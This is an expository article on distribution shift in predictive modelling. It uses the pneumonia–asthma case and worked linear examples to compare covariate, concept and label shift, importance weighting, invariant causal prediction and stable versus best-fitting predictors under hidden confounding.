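# Stability versus predictability when a model is deployed under confounding and covariate shift

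## What can change between training and deployment?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a predictive model and the data it receives in deployment. Most machine-learning methods choose the model that predicts best on the available data, with no guarantee that it will predict well on other kinds of data. One common problem is confounding, in which an unmeasured cause influences both the model's inputs and the outcome, creating an association that may weaken or reverse elsewhere. Developers who expect this can leave out the relationships that look fragile, but the resulting model usually predicts less well in the setting where they built it. Researchers in statistics, causal inference and machine learning have studied when that loss of accuracy is worth accepting.

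### The asthma rule

A well-known example is a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), by Gregory Cooper and colleagues, compared eight methods, fitting each to 9,847 patients and testing it on 4,352 more. Neural networks were the most accurate models the team could train, but the team decided not to use them on real patients.

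*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explained why. One of the other methods learned readable if-then rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma than for other patients. The pattern was real, because asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the care there worked so well that fewer of them died. Since the rule learner had picked this up, the neural networks almost certainly had too, and nobody could look inside them to see what else they had picked up.

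Suppose that a hospital uses the model to decide whom to admit. The model predicts a low risk of death for an asthmatic patient, so the hospital sends the patient home. But asthmatics in the training data had a low risk because they received intensive care, which this patient will not get.

Testing on the original data would not have exposed this problem. The project randomly split records from 78 hospitals into a training set and a test set, so the asthma rule was equally accurate in both. Every patient in the database was an inpatient, so any model built from it has to assume that hospital patients with very low mortality would do no worse as outpatients. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), which describes the rule learner, states this assumption, but it is very probably false for asthmatics.

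This explanation is only probable, because it rests on medical judgement and intensive care was not among the 46 recorded features. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk, the doctors thought the pattern was probably true and gave another likely reason for it, which was that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. The matter is hard to settle with better data because, as Caruana (2017) pointed out in *Transparent ML*, it would be unethical to collect the correct data for asthma. Doing so would mean withholding care from people whom doctors consider to be in danger.

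Caruana and colleagues later fitted a model with separate terms that a doctor can read and edit. It learned the asthma pattern again, and they could repair it by deleting the asthma term. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. These patterns had gone unnoticed in the original project and may have the same explanation.

### Covariate shift, concept shift and label shift

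An environment is a setting that generates data with its own joint distribution of covariates X (the measured inputs) and response Y (the quantity to predict). *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment as a hospital, a period of time or a particular study, for example. The source is the environment where developers train the model, and the target is the one where they use it. In the pneumonia case, the source contains patients whom doctors had already admitted, and the target contains patients arriving at the hospital.

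A predictor's risk is its expected loss in one environment. With squared error, the risk of a predictor f in environment e is

R_e(f) = E_e[(Y − f(X))²].

The same f can have a different risk in every environment, because the average runs over different data.

To see what can differ, split the joint distribution in two:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X).

The factor P(X) describes what kinds of cases occur, and P(Y | X) describes the response for a given kind of case. P(Y | X) is a distribution because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Older theory often assumed that Y was a fixed function of X. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) drops that assumption, partly to allow for hidden confounders.

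Covariate shift means that P(X) differs between environments; in the pure case, P(Y | X) does not. Concept shift means that P(Y | X) differs, which usually changes the best predictor. Label shift means that the frequency of each outcome, P(Y), changes, while the distribution of covariates given the outcome, P(X | Y), stays the same. Butler and colleagues keep "concept shift" for cases where P(X) stays constant, but the wider sense is more useful here because confounding tends to change both P(X) and P(Y | X).

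Take a clinic that wants to predict influenza from fever, with invented numbers. In the source half of the visitors have fever; 30% of those have flu, and so do 10% of the others. The best rule under squared error predicts exactly these two probabilities. The target could then differ in any of these ways:

- Covariate shift: the clinic starts to select visitors by temperature, so that 80% have fever. The chance of flu given fever is still 30%.
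- Concept shift: another virus now causes most of the fevers. Half of the visitors have fever, as before, but only 10% of them have flu.
- Label shift: an epidemic raises the share of visitors with flu from 20% to 60%. Fever is as common among flu patients as it was (75%), and as common among the rest (43.75%).

| Environment | Fever | Flu, given fever | Flu, given no fever | Risk of the source rule | Lowest possible risk |
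|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Covariate shift | 80% | 30% | 10% | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Concept shift | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| Label shift | 62.5% | 72% | 40% | 0.360 | 0.216 |

Under covariate shift, the rule's risk rises because the cases have become harder, but no other rule based on fever would do better. Under concept shift, the risk falls even though the rule is now wrong, so a developer who watched only the risk would see an improvement. Label shift also substantially changes P(Y | X), so it is a concept shift in the wider sense. It is a simple one, though, because the whole change depends on a single number, the share of visitors with flu.

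This is why *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) groups label shift with covariate shift among the changes that developers can often partly correct, for example by giving more weight to the source cases that are common in the target. The correction relies on a known part of the distribution staying fixed, so reweighting cannot correct a change in P(Y | X) when there is no such part.

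### Three causal graphs

A statistical description of a shift does not identify its cause. Butler and colleagues observe that P(Y | X) can change because the process producing Y changed, because the distribution of a hidden confounder changed, or because of who ended up in the data. These causes can look identical in the data but call for different remedies.

Structural causal models make the distinction explicit. In the definition that Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, use, each variable has an equation of the form

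V := f(direct causes of V, noise),

and the noise terms are independent of one another. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A shift is then a change in some particular part of the model, such as one equation or the distribution of one variable that has no causes in the graph, while everything else carries on as before.

Suppose the distribution of a hidden variable H differs between environments while the rest of the causal model stays fixed. What shifts then depends on which variables H directly affects.

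**If H acts on X only** (H → X → Y), the result is pure covariate shift. P(X) can change, and so can P(Y), because Y depends on X. But P(Y | X) stays the same, because H gives no further information about Y once X is known.

**H acts on Y only.** If X causes Y, P(Y | X) can shift but P(X) does not. If Y causes X, as a disease causes its symptoms, P(Y), P(X) and P(Y | X) can all shift but P(X | Y) does not, which is called label shift.

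**H acts on both** (X ← H → Y, with or without an arrow from X to Y). Here H is a hidden common cause. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) points out that P(X), P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) can then all shift at once. The joint distribution of X and Y given H stays the same, but this doesn't directly help someone fitting a model, because nobody observes H.

The reason P(Y | X) moves in the last graph is visible when one writes it as an average over the values h of the hidden variable:

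P(Y | X) = Σ_h P(Y | X, h) P(h | X).

The factor P(Y | X, h) is the same in every environment. The other factor, P(h | X), is the probability that a case with covariates X has the hidden cause h, and it depends on how common each value of H is in the environment.

Barboza and colleagues give a medical example in which X is a treatment, Y is recovery and H is the severity of the disease. The numbers used here are invented to illustrate it. Doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Among severe cases, 50% recover with the treatment and 40% without it; among mild cases, 90% and 80% do. The treatment therefore raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points in both groups. But in a source where half of the cases are severe, 58% of treated patients recover against 72% of untreated ones, because most treated patients are severely ill. Now suppose that only 20% of cases are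 severe in the target, while the doctors' habits and the drug's effects stay the same. Recovery rates become 70% for treated patients and about 78% for untreated ones, the share of patients who get the treatment drops from 50% to 32%, and overall recovery rises from 65% to about 75%.

A model that uses treatment to predict recovery would correctly predict 58% for treated patients in the source, but the same prediction would be wrong in the target. Knowing the true causal effect would not fully fix the problem. If doctors treated everyone, 70% would recover in the source and 82% in the target because, as Barboza and colleagues note, this causal quantity also depends on the mix of severity. When the equations are linear, an exact formula describes how the best predictor changes, which makes it possible to calculate the resulting error.

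In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) draw the pneumonia case with intensive care as an unrecorded step between asthma and death, and they mark the arrow from asthma to intensive care as the part that changes. The hidden variable here is therefore a consequence of asthma, not a common cause. The harm is of the same kind, because the model still relies on an association that passes through an unrecorded variable. In their graph, the risk of death given both asthma and intensive care is stable, so a model could have relied on it if the hospitals had recorded intensive care.

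All of this assumes that someone can draw the graph. Developers can often establish only a few of its arrows and have only a rough idea of which equations change. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) starts from this difficulty.

### What data the developer has

What a developer can do about a shift depends heavily on what data are to hand.

In **domain adaptation**, the developer has labelled data from the source (both X and Y) and unlabelled data from the target (X alone), and so can see how the covariates have shifted but not how the response has. Tasche (2023) explains that many joint distributions fit the same unlabelled target data equally well, so the developer must choose among them using an assumption, usually a causal one. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang, 2026) studies domain adaptation with a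 hidden common cause.

The flu clinic shows how much can hang on it. Suppose the developers learn only that 62.5% of the target's visitors have fever. If they assume label shift, they can solve

0.625 = 0.75q + 0.4375(1 − q)

for the share q of visitors with flu, and get 60%. If they assume covariate shift, they keep the old probabilities of 30% and 10%, and get 22.5%. The fever data cannot tell them which is right.

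In **domain generalisation**, the developer has labelled data from several sources and no data of any kind from the target. The developer can check which relationships held across the past environments, but has to assume that the new environment will differ from the old ones in the same ways the old ones differed from each other. The pneumonia project had 78 hospitals to compare, but the asthma rule would have passed this check if all of them rushed asthmatics to intensive care.

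Sometimes the developer also has **a few target labels**. The developer can use these to estimate the target risk directly, if noisily, and to detect a concept shift that would not show in unlabelled data. Ambrosino and colleagues planned a similar check, evaluating their chosen model on a separate study that included outpatients. But doctors had chosen which patients went home, so the outpatients may have included few asthmatics who looked at all unwell.

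### Using every association, or only the ones that last

A model gains predictability (low risk in the source) by using every association that helps there, whatever its cause, but it gains stability by using only associations that are likely to last. Stability here means little change from one environment to the next, though the word has several more exact meanings. The asthma term improved predictions for hospital patients, so deleting it makes predictions of deaths on the ward less accurate.

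Suppose the developers in the flu clinic example distrust fever as a predictor and predict a 20% chance of flu for everybody. In the source, this raises the risk from 0.150, for the rule that uses fever, to 0.160. After the concept shift, ignoring fever lowers the risk from 0.110 to 0.100. After the covariate shift, it raises the risk from 0.186 to 0.196. In the epidemic, it raises the risk from 0.360 to 0.400, because fever is still quite informative about who has flu even though the old probabilities are far too low. Discarding an association helps only if the association breaks down enough after training.

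Subbaswamy and colleagues also found, in simulated and real data, that their stable models limited worst-case error, while models that used unstable associations could do better on average across environments. How much stability a model should have therefore depends on how large a shift one wants to guard against.

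## How does a hidden common cause make the best predictor change?

In a linear causal model, one can calculate exactly how a change in a hidden common cause affects the best predictor. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues do this with two equations, one for the response and one for the covariates.

### The linear model

The equations are

Y = ⟨β\*, X⟩ + ⟨γ, H⟩ + U

X = ΘZ + ΔH + W.

X is a list of d measured covariates, and Y is a single number. ⟨β\*, X⟩ is the weighted sum β\*₁X₁ + … + β\*_dX_d. The weights β\* are the causal coefficients, so raising one covariate by a unit while holding everything else fixed changes Y by that covariate's weight. The other four variables are unmeasured.

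- H is the hidden common cause, which may have several components. It appears in both equations. The weights γ give its direct effect on Y, and the matrix Δ gives its effect on each covariate.
- Z is another hidden influence on the covariates, through the matrix Θ. It affects Y only by way of X.
- W and U are noise in the covariates and in the response.

These four variables are independent of one another. Only the distribution of H differs between environments, so every difference between the source and the target comes from that shift.

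Z is similar to an instrumental variable in economics, which affects a covariate and affects the outcome only through that covariate. Economists use instruments to separate causal effects from confounding, but they have to observe them. Here the model requires only that something like Z exists.

Dharmakeerthi and colleagues illustrate the model with Guido Tabellini's data on European regions. The task is to use data from rural regions to predict economic output in urban ones, based on historical institutions, literacy, school enrolment, culture and urbanisation. Urbanisation is a natural candidate for part of H, since it probably influenced both a region's culture and its output. Institutions are a candidate for part of Z.

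The result also assumes that Z, U and W have mean zero, and that the noise W is uncorrelated across covariates and has the same variance τ² in each. The simplest version further requires Z and H to push the covariates in perpendicular directions. This is a strong assumption, because a hidden cause such as wealth could easily affect the same measurements as Z does.

### Deriving the best linear predictor

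The best linear predictor in environment e has the coefficients β that minimise the risk E_e[(Y − ⟨β, X⟩)²]. Setting the derivative to zero gives the usual least-squares solution,

β_e = Σ_e⁻¹ E_e[XY], where Σ_e = E_e[XXᵀ].

Now replace Y by its equation:

E_e[XY] = Σ_e β\* + E_e[XHᵀ]γ + E_e[XU].

The last term is zero, because U is independent of X and has mean zero. In the middle term, the only part of X that is related to H is ΔH, so E_e[XHᵀ] = ΔΛ_e, where Λ_e = E_e[HHᵀ] is the second moment of H. (If H is a single variable with mean zero, this is just its variance.) The result is

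β_e = β\* + Σ_e⁻¹ΔΛ_eγ.

The best predictor's coefficients are therefore the causal coefficients plus a bias. The bias changes with the environment because it depends on Λ_e, while the causal coefficients stay the same. If H has no effect on Y (γ = 0) or no effect on X (Δ = 0), the bias is zero.

With perpendicular directions and a single hidden cause of variance λ, the formula simplifies to

β_e = β\* + [λ / (λ + τ²)] γΔ.

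Least squares uses the covariates partly as a noisy measurement of H, because H helps to predict Y. The fraction in square brackets is the share of that measurement's variance that comes from H rather than from noise. This share grows with the variance of H, so the best predictor stays close to the causal coefficients when H hardly varies and adds nearly all of γΔ to them when H varies a lot.

Proposition 1 of Dharmakeerthi and colleagues is the general form of this result. If the second moment of H differs between the source and the target, then the best linear predictor also differs for some values of γ. With a single hidden cause, it differs for any nonzero γ. With several, the best predictor can stay the same if the change is confined to a component of H that has no direct effect on Y.

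A more flexible model would not necessarily escape the problem. Under squared error the best predictor of any form is the conditional mean,

E_e[Y | X] = ⟨β\*, X⟩ + ⟨γ, E_e[H | X]⟩.

When H, Z and W are normally distributed and H has mean zero, E_e[H | X] is a linear function of X. The conditional mean is then the best linear predictor, and it changes by the same formula. A neural network with unlimited source data would learn the source's linear rule and be just as wrong in the target as a linear regression.

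### An example with two covariates

Take the model

X1 = Z + W1

X2 = H + W2

Y = X1 + bX2 + H + U,

in which all the variables on the right, apart from X1 and X2 themselves, are independent with mean zero. Z, W1, W2 and U have variance 1. H has variance 1 in the source and 9 in the target. The number b is the causal effect of X2 on Y, and it can take any value.

In the source, H accounts for half of the variance of X2. When X2 is one unit above average, the best guess is that H is half a unit above average, so the best coefficient on X2 is b + 0.5. In the target, H accounts for nine tenths of the variance of X2, so the best coefficient is b + 0.9. The best coefficient on X1 is 1 in both the source and the target because H does not affect X1.

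To find the risks, consider any predictor with coefficient 1 on X1 and b + c on X2. Its error is

Y − X1 − (b + c)X2 = (1 − c)H − cW2 + U,

and so its risk, when H has variance λ, is

R = (1 − c)²λ + c² + 1.

The expression no longer depends on b. The source-best predictor has c = 0.5, so its risk is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5 in the source and 2.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 3.5 in the target.

| Predictor | Coefficient on X2 | Risk in the source | Risk in the target |
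|---|---|---|---|
| Source-best | b + 0.5 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| Target-best | b + 0.9 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Causal coefficients | b | 2.00 | 10.00 |

The source-best predictor's risk rises by 2. Part of this rise is unavoidable, because a more variable H makes Y harder to predict, and even the best linear predictor in the target has a risk of 1.9. The remaining 1.6 of the rise comes from using the wrong coefficient, and equals the squared error in the coefficient times the variance of X2 in the target, (0.9 − 0.5)² × 10. More source data would not reduce this part.

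Knowing b exactly would not help either. A predictor with the true causal coefficients has the highest risk in both columns because it ignores the information X2 carries about H. Some bias in the regression coefficient improves prediction in both environments, but the best amount of bias differs between them.

A developer could also miss the problem by judging accuracy by the share of variance explained. If b is zero, the variance of Y grows from 4 in the source to 12 in the target, and the share explained by the source-best predictor rises from 62.5% to about 71%. The predictor seems to have improved, but the best predictor in the target would explain about 84%.

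All of these figures depend only on variances. If the variables are also normal, no predictor has a lower risk than the best linear one. Without normality, the best predictor can change even when the variance of H does not. Suppose that H is normal with variance 1 in the source but is −1 or 1 with equal probability in the target. Its variance is still 1, so the best linear predictor stays the same, and a check of second moments alone would find no shift. But with normal noise, the conditional mean of H given X2 changes from a straight line, 0.5X2, to an S-shaped curve, tanh(X2).

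### If H affects only one side

Now remove H from the equation for Y, leaving

Y = X1 + bX2 + U.

The variance of X2 still rises from 2 to 10, so the covariates shift as much as before. But the best coefficients are now 1 and b in both environments, and the risk is 1 in both. A developer with plenty of source data can find these coefficients by ordinary least squares and use them in the target with no added risk. This is pure covariate shift, and Dharmakeerthi and colleagues present their model as an extension of it.

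Suppose instead that H stays in the equation for Y but disappears from X2, so that X2 = W2. The best coefficients are again 1 and b everywhere. The risk rises from 2 to 10 because H now acts as extra noise in Y. No predictor that uses only X1 and X2 can lower this risk, since they carry no information about H. The best predictor for the source stops being the best for the target only when H affects both X2 and Y.

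### What importance weighting corrects

The classic remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting, which Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analysed for cases such as sample surveys, where the sample's covariates are distributed differently from the population's. Each source case gets the weight

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x),

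where p_T and p_S are the densities of the covariates in the target and the source. Estimating the weights requires covariates from the target, but no labels.

Weighting helps when the model is too simple for the data, because the best fit then depends on which values of X are common. Suppose that Y equals X² exactly in both the source and the target, and a developer fits a straight line. X can be 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10% in the source and 10%, 45% and 45% in the target. The best line in the source has a slope of 1.63 and a mean squared error of 0.19, but its error in the target is 0.49. Weighting each value of X by its target probability divided by its source probability (0.22, 1 and 4.5) gives a line with a slope of 2.37. This is the best line for the target, with an error of 0.19.

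If the developer had fitted a quadratic, weighting would have been unnecessary. A model is well specified when the true P(Y | X) is among the distributions it can represent. Tian (2024) explains in *Lecture 3* why the weights then stop mattering. At each value of x, the true parameters have the highest expected log-likelihood, because any other parameters fall short by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is never negative. The true parameters are therefore at least as good as any others on average, whatever the distribution of x.

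Shimodaira showed that, as the sample grows, the density ratio is the optimal weight if the model is misspecified, and equal weights are optimal if it is correct. For moderate samples the best choice is between the two, and he proposed selecting the weights with a criterion that estimates expected loss.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this to finite samples and to every possible method. They studied ordinary maximum likelihood, which uses the source data without weights and ignores the target. Under regularity conditions, and once the sample of n cases is large enough, its risk in the target exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional, apart from a logarithmic factor, to

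Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n.

I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and the target. I_S measures how precisely the source data determine the parameters, and I_T measures how much an error in the parameters increases the loss in the target. Ge and colleagues also proved that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if it uses the target's covariates.

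In the two-covariate example without H in the equation for Y, the trace is 2/2 + 10/2 = 6, compared with 2 if there were no shift. The covariate shift therefore triples the excess risk from estimation error, but with 600 source cases that risk is still only about 0.01, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The excess risk of 1.6 caused by confounding does not shrink with sample size.

Weighting also has a drawback. Ge and colleagues' result for weighted maximum likelihood requires the density ratio to have an upper limit, and in the example it has none. With normal variables, the weight is 0.45 at X2 = 0, 2.7 at X2 = 3 and about 600 at X2 = 6. Nearly 6% of target cases have X2 above 6 or below −6, but only about one source case in 45,000 does. The weights therefore have infinite variance, and a weighted fit would depend heavily on whether the source data happened to include a few of these extreme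 cases.

For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues found cases where ordinary maximum likelihood converges to the wrong parameters even with unlimited data, while the weighted version converges to the right ones. Their proof that the weighted version is optimal covers only some specially constructed problems. They also argued that good specification is becoming a more realistic assumption, because large modern models can represent almost any distribution. This is a fair reason to worry less about covariate shift, but not about confounding, because their results assume that P(Y | X) is the same in both environments.

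### Why weighting does not help under confounding

Let L(x) be the average squared error of a predictor f at covariate value x, computed in the source:

L(x) = E_S[(Y − f(X))² | X = x].

Weighting changes how often each x counts, so that

E_S[w(X)L(X)] = E_T[L(X)].

The right-hand side averages over the target's covariates, but L still contains the source's responses. The right-hand side therefore equals the target risk for every predictor only if P(Y | X) is the same in both environments. If a hidden common cause has changed P(Y | X), the weighted average is the risk in a hypothetical environment with the target's covariates and the source's relationship between X and Y. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues conclude that reweighting cannot fix the concept shift in their model.

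In the example with H in both equations and normal variables, the conditional mean of Y in the source is exactly X1 + (b + 0.5)X2. This function has the lowest average error at every value of X, so it remains the best under any weights. An ideal weighted regression, with exact weights and unlimited source data, would therefore still give X2 the coefficient b + 0.5, while the best coefficient in the target is b + 0.9.

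The weighted estimate of the risk is also misleading. In the source, the variance of Y given X is 1.5 at every value of X, so a developer who used weights to forecast the target risk would still get 1.5, but the true risk is 3.5. Using a well-specified model does not prevent this error. A linear model with normal noise is well specified in both the source and the target if U is also normal, but the parameters differ, and the source data determine only the source's parameters.

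If the variables are not normal, the source's conditional mean may be curved, and weighting can then move a linear fit towards the best straight approximation to the source's curve in the region where the target's covariates lie. This would improve predictions in the target only by chance.

### When the slope changes sign

The bias can be large enough to reverse a coefficient's sign. If b is −0.7, the best coefficient on X2 is −0.2 in the source and 0.2 in the target. The sign changes for any b between −0.9 and −0.5, so a developer could see a covariate's association with the response change direction even though its causal effect stayed constant.

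Pooling data from several environments can also reverse the apparent relationship between X and Y. Reddy and colleagues simulated environments that differed in the mean of a hidden cause and overlapped little. Y increased with X within every environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data had a negative slope, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Three methods designed to generalise to new environments behaved similarly in their simulations. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features whose best predictor is the same in every environment, variance risk extrapolation penalises differences in risk between environments, and group DRO minimises the risk in the worst environment.

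A version of the two-covariate example shows how such a reversal arises. In this version, b is still −0.7 and H still has variance 1 within each environment, but the mean of H is −3 in one environment and 3 in the other, with equal amounts of data from each. If the developer fits an intercept, the change in mean affects only the intercept, and the best slope on X2 is −0.2 in both environments. In the pooled data, however, the variance of H is 10 because it includes the difference between the two means, so the best slope is −0.7 + 10/11, or about 0.21.

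The relationship learned from pooled data, which Reddy and colleagues call incorrect, does misdescribe how X affects Y, but it is not always worse for prediction. In this version of the example, the pooled line has a risk of 1.91 in each environment. The line fitted in one environment has a risk of 1.5 there and 10.5 in the other, where its intercept is wrong. The pooled line avoids most of this error because a high X2 usually means the case comes from the environment with the higher H. However, deliberately raising X2 would lower Y by 0.7 per unit, even though the pooled line slopes upwards.

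## What can stay the same when the environment changes?

When a hidden common cause shifts, the best predictor changes, but other quantities can stay the same. Researchers call several of these quantities "stable" or "invariant", and a predictor can be stable in one sense but not in another.

### Five kinds of stability

A representation φ(X) is anything computed from the covariates, such as a subset of them or a weighted sum. Five things might stay the same across environments:

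- The distribution of Y given the representation, P(Y | φ(X)). Dharmakeerthi and colleagues call this causal stability. Researchers in causal inference look for it by comparing labelled data from several environments.
- The distribution of the representation itself, P(φ(X)), which they call distributional stability. This is the usual aim in domain adaptation, where the developer has no target labels to compare. It goes back to an upper bound on the target risk by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, which combines the source risk with a distance between the source and target distributions of φ(X).
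- The best-fitting coefficients, which invariant risk minimisation tries to hold constant.
- The risk, which variance risk extrapolation tries to equalise.
- The causal coefficients, which economists estimate with instruments or experiments.

Some of these can change while others stay the same. In the flu clinic example, concept shift changed P(Y | X) but not P(X), and covariate shift changed the risk but not P(Y | X). A stable distribution is easy to achieve but can be useless, since a representation that ignores every covariate never changes.

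Wang and Veitch (2022) found in *A Unified Causal View of Domain Invariant Representation Learning* that popular methods for learning invariant representations enforce different invariances, each suited to a different causal structure. They concluded that developers should choose the method to match the structure.

### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses the first kind of stability to find causes. The distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same when something disturbs the other variables or the causes themselves. The method therefore looks for sets of covariates whose relationship with Y is the same in every environment, and keeps only the covariates that all these sets share.

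The method assumes that, for some set S\* of covariates, the equation

Y = μ + ⟨a, X⟩ + ε

holds in every environment with the same coefficients a, which are zero outside S\*. The noise ε must be independent of the covariates in S\* and have the same distribution everywhere. The distribution of X can change in any way, and nobody needs to know what changed it. But the environment must not act directly on Y. Peters and colleagues state the condition as "no intervention on the target or a hidden confounder".

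The procedure has two steps:

1. For each subset of the covariates, test whether a regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and the same residual variance in every environment.
2. Report the covariates that appear in every subset that passes.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then S\* passes with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever S\* passes, every reported covariate belongs to it. So the method reports a false cause with probability at most α, though it may miss true ones.

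If b = 1 and H is left out of the equation for Y in the two-covariate example, then Y = X1 + X2 + U. The variance of X2 still rises from 2 to 10.

| Covariates used | Coefficients | Residual variance, source | Residual variance, target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 | 13 | Fails |
| X1 | 1 in both | 3 | 11 | Fails |
| X2 | 1 in both | 3 | 3 | Passes |
| X1 and X2 | 1 and 1 in both | 1 | 1 | Passes |

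The method would report X2 but not X1. X1 is also a cause, but its distribution never changed, so the data contain no evidence about it. With only one environment, every subset would pass, including the empty one, and the method would report nothing. Peters and colleagues prove that it can find all the direct causes if the environments are varied enough, for example if each covariate is the only one intervened on in at least one environment.

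They also applied the test to gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, clearly varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, so the empty set of predictors failed the test. The difference was no longer significant given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, which makes YPL273W a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity.

Now put H back, so that Y = X1 + X2 + H + U. With no covariates, the variance of Y is 8 in the source and 40 in the target. With X1 alone, the coefficient is stable but the residual variance rises from 6 to 38. In any regression that includes X2, the coefficient on X2 is 1.5 in the source and 1.9 in the target. Given enough data, every subset fails. An analyst should conclude that the assumption is false, because S\* would almost always have passed if it were true.

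The method therefore excludes hidden common causes that shift, which is the problem that concerns Dharmakeerthi and colleagues. They add that observational data often lack some of the direct causes, and that regression on causes becomes too conservative when the environments are not diverse enough.

### Directions that the hidden cause does not reach

Proposition 2 of Dharmakeerthi and colleagues requires the columns of Θ and Δ, which are the directions in which Z and H push the covariates in their model, to have length one and be perpendicular to one another. If a predictor may use only the directions in Θ, so that its coefficients have the form β = Θα, then the best α is the same in every environment, however strongly H affects Y.

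The proof takes three steps. Least squares gives

α_e = (ΘᵀΣ_eΘ)⁻¹ Θᵀ E_e[XY],

and the previous section showed that E_e[XY] = Σ_eβ\* + ΔΛ_eγ, where Λ_e is the second moment of H. Since ΘᵀΔ = 0, multiplying by Θᵀ removes the confounding term and leaves ΘᵀΣ_eβ\*.

Next, the second moment of the covariates is

Σ_e = Θ E[ZZᵀ] Θᵀ + ΔΛ_eΔᵀ + τ²I.

Multiplying this by Θᵀ removes Λ_e for the same reason, so that ΘᵀΣ_e = MΘᵀ, with M = E[ZZᵀ] + τ²I. Putting these together,

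α_e = M⁻¹MΘᵀβ\* = Θᵀβ\*,

which does not depend on the environment.

In the running example, H affects X2 but not X1, so this invariant-subspace predictor uses only X1 and omits X2's causal effect, b. Its coefficients therefore match the causal ones only if b is zero.

The same calculation gives stable coefficients for any directions perpendicular to Δ, even if Z and H affect the same covariates. For example, if X1 = Z + H + W1 and X2 = H + W2, the difference X1 − X2 contains no H, and regressing Y on this difference gives the same slope in every environment. However, the slope is no longer just a projection of the causal coefficients.

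### Do the notions coincide?

Dharmakeerthi and colleagues write that causal stability and distributional stability align in their model. The running example shows that this is only partly true. The variance of X1 is 2 in every environment, so X1 has distributional stability. To see whether it has causal stability, write Y as

Y = X1 + (b + 1)H + bW2 + U.

Given X1, the mean of Y is always X1, but its variance is

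(b + 1)²λ + b² + 1,

where λ is the variance of H. For b = 1 this is 6 in the source and 38 in the target. So P(Y | X1) changes, although they define causal stability as keeping this whole distribution the same. It stays fixed only if b = −1, when the causal effect of X2 happens to cancel the direct effect of H.

Proposition 2 proves only that the best coefficients agree. This may be enough for making a point prediction, but not for knowing how wrong that prediction could be. With normal variables and b = 1, an interval that covers 95% of cases in the source would cover only about 56% in the target.

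Stable coefficients do not guarantee correct average predictions either, because the proposition allows the mean of H to change. If b = 1 and the mean of H rises from 0 to 3 in the target, the mean of Y rises by 6 while the mean of X1 stays the same.

### The constant-risk predictor

One can instead look for a predictor whose risk stays the same. For any coefficients β, the prediction error is

Y − ⟨β, X⟩ = ⟨v, H⟩ + terms that do not involve H,

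where v = γ − Δᵀ(β − β\*). The other terms have the same distribution in every environment and are independent of H. The change in risk is therefore ⟨v, (Λ_T − Λ_S)v⟩.

Proposition 4 of Dharmakeerthi and colleagues expresses this through the covariates, whose second moments a developer can measure:

R_T(β) = R_S(β) + ⟨β − β°, (Σ_T − Σ_S)(β − β°)⟩, where β° = β\* + Δγ.

If β equals β°, the second term is zero and the risk is the same in both environments. In the running example, β° has coefficients 1 on X1 and b + 1 on X2. Its error is

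Y − X1 − (b + 1)X2 = U − W2,

so its risk is 2 whatever the variance of H. This predictor treats X2 as if it measured H exactly, which removes H from the error and puts the measurement noise W2 in its place. Its coefficient on X2 is also the limit of the best coefficient, b + λ/(λ + 1), as H becomes more and more variable. In the source it costs 0.5 in risk compared with the source-best predictor, and whether this is worth paying depends on the size of the shift.

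Other predictors also have constant risk, since the coefficient on X1 can take any value as long as the coefficient on X2 is b + 1. If the coefficient on X1 is zero, for example, the risk is 4 in every environment. Here, "constant-risk predictor" means the one of these with the lowest risk, β°.

The next table compares three predictors for b = 1. The slope comes from regressing Y on the prediction, so a slope of 1 means that rescaling the predictions would not improve them. Each cell gives the source value, then the target value.

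| Predictor | Variance of the prediction | Slope of Y on the prediction | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant-subspace, X1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 6, 38 |
| Causal coefficients, X1 + X2 | 4, 12 | 1.25, 1.75 | 2, 10 |
| Constant-risk, X1 + 2X2 | 10, 42 | 0.80, 0.95 | 2, 2 |

Each predictor is stable in a way that the others are not. The constant-risk predictor's predictions are too extreme in both environments, and shrinking them by 20% in the source or 5% in the target would make them more accurate. But the right amount of shrinkage depends on the variance of H, so applying it would make the predictor unstable again.

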